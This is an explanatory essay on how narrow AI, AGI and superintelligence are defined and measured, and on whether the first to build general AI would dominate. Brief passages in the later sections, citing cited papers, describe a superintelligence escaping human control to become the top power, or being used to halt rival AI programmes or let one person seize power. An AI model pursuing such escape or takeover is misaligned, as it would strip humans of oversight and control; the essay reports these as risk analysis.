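# Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and whether the first to build general AI would dominate

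## What do narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do work people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or planning a route. Writers on its future commonly sort AI systems into three tiers. Narrow AI performs one task or one family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Researchers drew up these categories, and policymakers now use them too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, Glenn complained that governments had written principles for narrow AI while paying little attention to AGI. Glenn argued that how AGI starts out will determine whether superintelligence "will evolve to benefit humanity or not".

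### An example of each tier

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists it beside AlphaFold, a later system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence better than any human scientist. Both are narrow AI. In *Artificial general intelligence*, the engineers' association IEEE distinguishes a narrow system from a general one because it does well within its task but "cannot apply what it has learned elsewhere".

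A narrow system can therefore be extremely good at what it does. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, as Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. The first ones were general but barely articulate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper that models the race to AGI, instead counts language models as narrow because developers train them for a specific task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, replies in effect that predicting the next word is a peculiar task, since doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. The transfer test supports his view, because language models do many things that nobody directly trained them to do.

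An imagined example of AGI is safer to use than a real one. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, part of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes a research hospital where one system analyses all incoming patient data, keeps up with every new medical paper, suggests diagnoses, designs treatments, manages clinical trials and schedules staff. It does each task at least as well as the hospital's best specialist. The same system could learn to run a company instead.

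That is a demanding version of AGI, and definitions vary widely in what they require. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human-level ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also quotes the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and it lists definitions that ignore ability and instead require $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which the same two philosophers wrote with a third,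 keeps that level of proficiency but requires it only for most cognitive tasks.

Definitions of AGI differ widely. No one person is as good as the best chemist, the best lawyer and the best general, so a machine that was would be closer to superintelligence than to an ordinary office worker. Two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may have different machines in mind. Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term because they think it can't be defined precisely or measured, and that others suspect companies like it for that reason, since a firm can always announce progress towards an undefined milestone.

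Superintelligence has a more stable definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* stresses that the definition, as rephrased in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, requires superiority in "virtually all domains", which excludes chess programs. *Keep the Future Human* suggests imagining, as a bare minimum, a crowd of AGIs that are each more capable than the top human expert, run at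 a hundred times human speed and coordinate superbly.

### Where the terms came from

The founders of artificial intelligence didn't need the word "general" because they took generality for granted. In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for support for a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) rests on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these goals within the summer, and thought the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs rather than computing power.

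Superintelligence was defined before general AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Vernor Vinge quotes this definition in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to design better ones. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His article opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

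By the 1990s, the field had largely stopped talking about building real thinking machines. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who still did, told Musser that anyone who spoke of it was considered "a nutcase". The term "artificial general intelligence" originated in this period in a paper by Mark Gubrud, written at the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) deals mostly with the military consequences of machines that build things molecule by molecule, but it also discusses AI as a further threat to peace. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed.

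Few people noticed. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, contributed to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues' *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which confirms that he knew nothing of Gubrud's paper. It dates the coinage to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" and 2005.

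The book defines AGI differently from Gubrud, and the difference still causes trouble. Gubrud asked whether a machine could replace a human brain on the job, while Goertzel and Pennachin required self-understanding, autonomous self-control and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system "didn't know about at the time of their creation". A machine with every skill already built in could meet Gubrud's standard but would fail theirs. Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) presents the AGI movement as a return to the "original ambitious goals of the AI field", and the Dartmouth proposal supports that description.

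### Narrow and general are not weak and strong

Some reference works, including EBSCO's research guide and *Keep the Future Human*, give "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI. The term comes from the philosopher John Searle, who meant something else by it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. He did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with the Chinese room thought experiment.

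Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and in time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, though he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer does what he does in the room. Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system (man, rulebook and scratch paper) does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what any of the symbols meant.

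Searle's argument places no limit on what machines can do, since the answers that come out of the room are perfect. If he is right, a superintelligence could outperform every human being and understand nothing. His example also shows that the distinction between weak and strong AI is separate from the one between narrow and general AI. He chose a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. The program was very narrow, yet its admirers made the strong claim that it understood the stories. Gubrud said that general systems need not be "conscious", and Bostrom's definition leaves the question open. Economic and political dominance depends on what a system can do, whether or not it understands.

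### Some working vocabulary

A *model* is the core of a modern AI system. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Training* is the process that sets these numbers. In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next word of a text, and a computer adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. The computer repeats this across an enormous quantity of writing. Later rounds of training reward the model for useful answers or for solving problems. *Compute* is the processing power needed to train and run a model. METR attributes the recent improvement in language models to more compute, data and parameters, together with better algorithms.

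A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with one another or with people. Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

An *AI agent* is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Its developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It takes a step, receives the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it reaches a goal or stops without reaching it. This makes it harder to say whether an ability belongs to the model or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues admit that testing a model with its tools is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent, but they recommend it because people use the whole system.

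An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, or weights, the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer can't take back copies that others have downloaded. Other developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. The *frontier* is the level of the most capable systems at a given time.

### Two claims about the tiers

People who use the three tiers often also believe two claims about them. The stage claim is that the tiers are distinct stages, so AI passes from narrow to general to superintelligent with a recognisable crossing each time. The winner-takes-all claim is that whoever makes one of those crossings first will dominate everyone else economically and politically.

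Politicians and scholars both make the winner-takes-all claim. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the party that comes second gets a payoff of about zero, because the first will have superintelligent capabilities that speed up everything from research to weapons. The paper cites Bostrom for this assumption, and its model does not test it. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the first to build a superintelligence could use it, by threat or by force, to stop every other AI programme and so make its lead permanent.

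The two claims are linked because a race needs a finishing line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in a footnote that countries compete over the size of their economies, but there is no "GDP race" because no level of GDP would end the contest. The only finishing line they can find for AI is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Without it, a country that fell behind could eventually catch up. The finishing line is therefore domination, not AGI, and they accept that some other level of AI might provide it. Calling it a race *to AGI* assumes that AGI would bring domination and that having AGI is very different from almost having it, which is where the stage claim comes in.

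Either claim could be true without the other. Nuclear weapons show that a sharp threshold can exist without producing a single winner. A country either has a working bomb or it does not, yet the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States, and the result was a stalemate. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats AI competition as a failure of coordination, the same could happen with AI if several developers reach the capability within a short time of one another, or if espionage, independent discovery or proliferation prevents anyone from keeping it to themselves.

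Conversely, one developer could come to dominate even if AI improves smoothly and nobody can say when it became general. If each improvement helps the leader make the next one sooner, a modest lead could widen every year until the others could not catch up.

Gubrud doubted both claims in the paper that first used the term AGI. He expected AI to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", which leaves no clear human-level stage. He also thought it implausible that any nation would gain a large enough lead to disarm its rivals. Arriving earlier would cost steeply more, so countries that spent much less might arrive only a little later, and nuclear weapons would deter an attack in the meantime. He made this argument about molecular manufacturing, then said most of it also applied to advanced AI. He still thought the fear that a rival might gain such a lead was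 enough to start an arms race.

### Who the winner might be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the winner loosely, as whichever "actor (state, company, etc.)" controls the decisive system. At least four candidates fit that definition, and winning would mean something different for each.

A company could win by taking most of the market for AI, and perhaps for the work that AI does. It would still be subject to a government's laws unless its AI systems had made it more powerful than that government. A state would win by using AI to gain military and economic superiority over other states. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had this in mind in 2024 when it urged Congress to set up a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Evidence that one company may take most of the market does not show that its home country will dominate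 the world, though people often infer the second from the first.

The third candidate is a bloc. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 refers to victory for "the United States and its allies", and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, hopes for a world in which democracies lead. A bloc has to agree on who controls the systems and who shares in the proceeds, and an ally without its own AGI might only change which country it depends on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* questions whether a victorious state would stay stable internally, and raises the possibility that a single person could use millions of superintelligent systems to seize power.

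The last candidate for dominance is the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with superintelligence might turn the present anarchy among nations into a hierarchy with itself at the top, but that a superintelligence which escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". The first developer would then lose along with everyone else.

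## How can one measure whether a system is general?

To know when a developer in a race to AGI has reached it, we need a way to measure generality. Excellence at one task isn't enough, since Deep Blue excelled at chess without being general. Measuring generality requires choosing a set of tasks, a passing mark and a way to combine the results. Researchers have made these choices so differently that a system can count as AGI by one definition and fall far short of it by another.

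### Success in every possible environment

The most ambitious definition leaves no task out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists had given and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then took "a wide range" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate, which gave them a formula:

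Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action based on the history so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their example environments, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and wins the coins if the guess is right. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. E contains all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so that no single environment can outweigh the rest.

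K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so Υ (upsilon) is the agent's success across all environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

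Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, a sensible person would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The choice of weighting matters because someone who weighted environments by how often people meet them would rank the same agents differently.

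Deep Blue scores very low on this scale despite being superb at chess, because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue scores almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program would beat it just by keeping a table of which actions had led to reward after which observations. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected future reward, is at the top of the scale. The formula ranks agents by generality, but it does not define a score at which an agent counts as AGI.

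Nobody can compute the score either. Finding K means finding the shortest program that describes an environment and ruling out every shorter one. Some of those shorter programs run for ever, and there is no general method for telling which of them will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter admit this and say they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. That is a fair defence of the definition, but a practical test could sample only a few environments, and its result would depend heavily on who chose them.

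### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can make a system almost arbitrarily skilled at a task they know about in advance by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

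Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. His formula averages over all the tasks in some chosen range:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

θ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the person measuring places on solving it. C is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula. P is the system's priors, or how much of the solution it contained before training. E is experience, the new and relevant information the system received during training (E no longer means the set of environments).

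Generalisation difficulty (GD) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of a solution that works in the final test a developer could not have derived from the system's starting state and the simplest solution that worked in training. Suppose the training examples are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both but fails if the test includes −0.1, whose correct label is "true". If the simplest training solution also works in the test, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system performs.

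Chollet defines generalization difficulty, priors and experience using Kolmogorov complexity, so his formula, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed. For practical testing, he created ARC, a benchmark of grid puzzles. He argued that a fair test should rely only on knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist, that agents pursue goals, and the basics of small numbers and geometry. A system would have "general" intelligence in his sense if it learned new skills across the range of human tasks about as efficiently as people do. He adds that general intelligence is "not a binary property" but a spectrum.

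By this measure, a model that had read most of the internet might do thousands of things well and still score poorly, because it needed so much experience to learn them. A machine that knew almost nothing but learned like a bright child would score highly, though an employer would hire the first. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that language models' ARC scores were a poor guide to which models people preferred, and that trends on ARC did not carry over to practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting information. Still, learning efficiency matters a great deal for work that nobody has done before, including much scientific research, because there is little or no data to train on.

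### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines general AI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition is the closest to the question of dominance, since a company that owned such systems could in principle compete with most of the workforce. The autonomy requirement excludes a system that does excellent work but needs a person to supervise every step.

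The rest of the wording is vague. "Most" work could mean most hours or most wages, which cover quite different sets of jobs. It is also unclear whether manual work counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) infer in *Levels of AGI* that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. A test based on current wages would also drift towards whatever machines still do badly, because people stop earning much from a job once machines do it cheaply. A list of jobs from a fixed year would avoid this, but the charter doesn't give one.

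Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind like the definition's focus on what systems can do, but they object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. They also point out that a system creates economic value only once it is in use, and that law or public opinion may keep a capable system out of use. They would therefore define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not it is in use. That makes sense for measuring a machine, but a developer would gain little dominance from an AGI that nobody was allowed to use.

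Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that nobody could check OpenAI's definition, because the list of tasks to test would never stop growing. OpenAI also uses different wording in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that omits the definition's references to autonomy and work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since rewritten the company's principles to put less weight on a future AGI and more on present concerns.

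### Levels instead of a finishing line

Morris and colleagues drop the idea of a single threshold. They grade performance on one axis and generality on the other, much as car engineers grade self-driving systems by level. A narrow system has a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help. They filled in the grid with the systems of the time:

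| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None required | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
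| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The grid turns some disputes about whether AGI exists into disputes about which level a system has reached. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they were general. Morris and colleagues classify those models as "Emerging AGI" because they are general but too unreliable to rank higher. They think most older definitions of AGI correspond to level 2, and OpenAI's to level 4.

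Level 2 is harder to reach than it looks because the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A test of written English, for example, would compare the system with literate people. For professional skills, a "Competent" general system would have to match the median tax lawyer at tax law and the median translator at translation, which hardly any person can do.

The framework also lacks a test. Morris and colleagues say that classifying a system unambiguously would require a standard benchmark, which they do not supply, and that their examples are approximate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the levels highly for making generality explicit, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. It also points out that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or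 choosing benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them. This means that Google DeepMind would in effect help set the standards for judging its own products.

Another weakness is that the performance axis has six grades while the generality axis has only two. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's impact requires specifying how general it is. They propose a scale from G.0 to G.5. A system at G.0 can do nothing in any domain. A system at G.1 has a single speciality, such as one game, and one at G.2 covers a family of closely related tasks. G.3 spans several domains that call on different abilities, G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them.

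On this scale AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car is at G.2, because driving combines many tasks. Both would count as "narrow" on a two-column grid. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, although Sonnet could use tools and carry out longer sequences of actions, so the scale does separate breadth from other abilities. Its weak point is the word "majority", because whether a system masters most human domains depends on where one draws the boundaries between them. One could always subdivide the areas where a system is strong until they made up more than half.

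### Ten domains and one percentage

Psychologists have spent a century working out how to divide human cognition into distinct abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition according to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which researchers derived from patterns in how people score on large numbers of ability tests. Most major intelligence tests follow this theory.

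The framework has ten domains, each worth 10%, and a system with all ten in full is an AGI. The domains break down further. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture at 2% each, with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Anyone can give the tasks to a system by hand and judge the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, and the results are now historical:

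| Domain (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning (unfamiliar problems) | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage (learning and keeping new information) | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts without inventing them) | 4% | 4% |
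| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The definition deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues say it measures human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI and does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore score 100% and still not meet OpenAI's definition, since a well-educated adult can't do most jobs without further training.

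GPT-5's total of 57% is hard to interpret because a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

### The trouble with averages

An average score can hide large gaps in a system's abilities. If system A scores 50% in all ten domains, and system B scores 90% in five and 10% in the other five, both average 50%. The method Hendrycks and colleagues use would therefore rate them as equally close to AGI, even though B is very weak in half of the domains.

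Other kinds of average give A and B different results. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. It is still 50% for A, but for B it is the square root of 90 × 10, which is 30%. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. For B that sum is 5/90 + 5/10, or about 0.56, so the mean is 18%. Low scores pull these averages down more than high scores pull them up.

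Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, points out that all three belong to one family. For scores s₁ to sₙ,

AGI(p) = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. So the lower p is, the less strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Fourati averages AGI(p) over the range from −1 to 1, which equals the area under the curve divided by two. System A gets 50% again, because its average is the same for every p. System B gets about 31.5%.

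Fourati applied this to the published scores of the OpenAI models. GPT-4's score fell from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24% (he gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58% rather than 57%). He then imagined a successor that improved only in memory storage, where its score rose from 0% to 30%. This would add three points to the ordinary average but raise the coherence score substantially.

The measure is better than a plain average at telling A from B, but its exact figures mean little. A single zero score would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on that floor, and a floor a thousand times higher would roughly double it. Fourati also argues that his figures match hard reasoning benchmarks better than the plain average does. GPT-5's 24% is near the 10% to 18% that its versions scored on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to ARC. This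 is weak support, because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the questions.

The bigger issue is which weaknesses should disqualify a system. Fourati argues that a system is limited by its weakest essential part, just as human reasoning depends on working memory. But a deaf mathematician would score almost nothing for auditory processing, and no sensible measure would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. The case for disqualification is much stronger for memory storage, since a worker who retained nothing from one day to the next would struggle in most jobs. Penalizing every gap equally is therefore about as arbitrary as weighting every domain equally. A gap also matters less if a company can pair the system with people or software that fill it, and the company may then care more about the system's strengths than its balance.

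Even two systems with the same scores in every domain may differ in generality. Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, but explain that this average isn't enough, because one model might fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and measure how widely the successes are spread. A model that succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty and then declines cleanly counts as more general than one whose successes are scattered, and its users can better predict when it will fail.

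### A profile instead of a score

Google DeepMind's second framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in 2026, does not combine the results. It has its own ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Mathematics and reading are not separate faculties, and speed, which makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, is measured alongside every faculty.

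Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people. In their own procedure, researchers give a system a broad range of tasks for each of ten faculties, and a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has finished secondary school or the equivalent. The researchers then calculate the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

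The paper doesn't specify what profile of scores across the ten faculties would amount to AGI. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the human sample, though the paper calls for more scrutiny before drawing conclusions from such a result.

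"Above the median on all ten" is a strict standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would meet it, because the chance halves with each faculty. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but it is still well below half. Many ordinary adults with good general intelligence would fail. System B would fail too, and its profile would show on which faculties, which the 50% and 31.5% figures do not.

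So far this test is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles of hypothetical systems, and they say that good benchmarks are missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Claims about how general the systems of 2026 are must rest on less complete evidence.

### Are people general?

All these definitions except universal intelligence compare machines with people. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, reply that people aren't general. They argue that evolution fitted us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and that we overlook the others because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is in their view good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays far better isn't particularly hard to write. If human intelligence is specialised,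 a machine that matches it has not become general, and they conclude that definitions such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues are self-contradictory.

The premise is not new, and some of the people they criticise share it. Legg and Hutter wrote that much of the brain is "quite specialised" for handling information from the senses, and wondered whether people would score very highly on universal intelligence. Chollet gives the best examples. People find good short routes between a small number of points almost as fast as they can look at them, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and helpless in four.

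Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have both rejected the argument, saying it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This reply is the stronger argument, because a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason.

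Chollet's answer is more convincing. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Bodies that evolved for running on the savanna can also swim, climb Everest and play basketball, and it's useful to have a word for that versatility even though no athlete could survive on Venus. Human intelligence is general in the same limited sense. Any measure needs some range of tasks, and the human range is the only one we know how to test. Goldfeder and colleagues call this limited generality a contradiction in terms. They respond to the complaint that they are quibbling over a word by saying that words matter when they define the goal for a whole field. They prefer the goal of a system that specialises and adapts quickly.

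They also argue that no system could be good at everything, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But that average counts all possible problems equally, and most of them have no pattern to find. Chollet notes that the problems that arise in our universe are not typical of these. The theorem therefore does not rule out a machine that beats people at every task they care about.

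The human range is the right one to use for judging who would dominate, because economies and armies run on tasks that people can do. But the objection does identify a limitation of intelligence tests, which include only problems that people can solve. A machine might reason easily in four dimensions while failing at something a child can do, and such a test would record only the failure.

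## Do the AI systems of 2026 count as general?

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, greeted reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived".

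Neither man gave a definition or a test. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that recounts the exchange, adds that the agreement once had a clause that AGI would trigger, but now has a fixed term instead. OpenAI's launch materials don't make the claim, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

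### Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, tried to supply the missing tests by comparing Astra against the measures of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by acknowledging that none of these measures is generally accepted.

The oldest proposed test is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse as a person would. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't account for. The society found evidence on these two tests only from earlier GPT models. Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nilsson's Employment Test requires a machine to do the jobs that people earn a living from. Astra has no body, so it could attempt the Coffee Test only if someone connected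 it to a robot.

The comparison also includes a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote in a post, reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, that he knew of no AI that had managed even one. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Forrester judges that Astra meets Forrester's own definition of "competent AGI".

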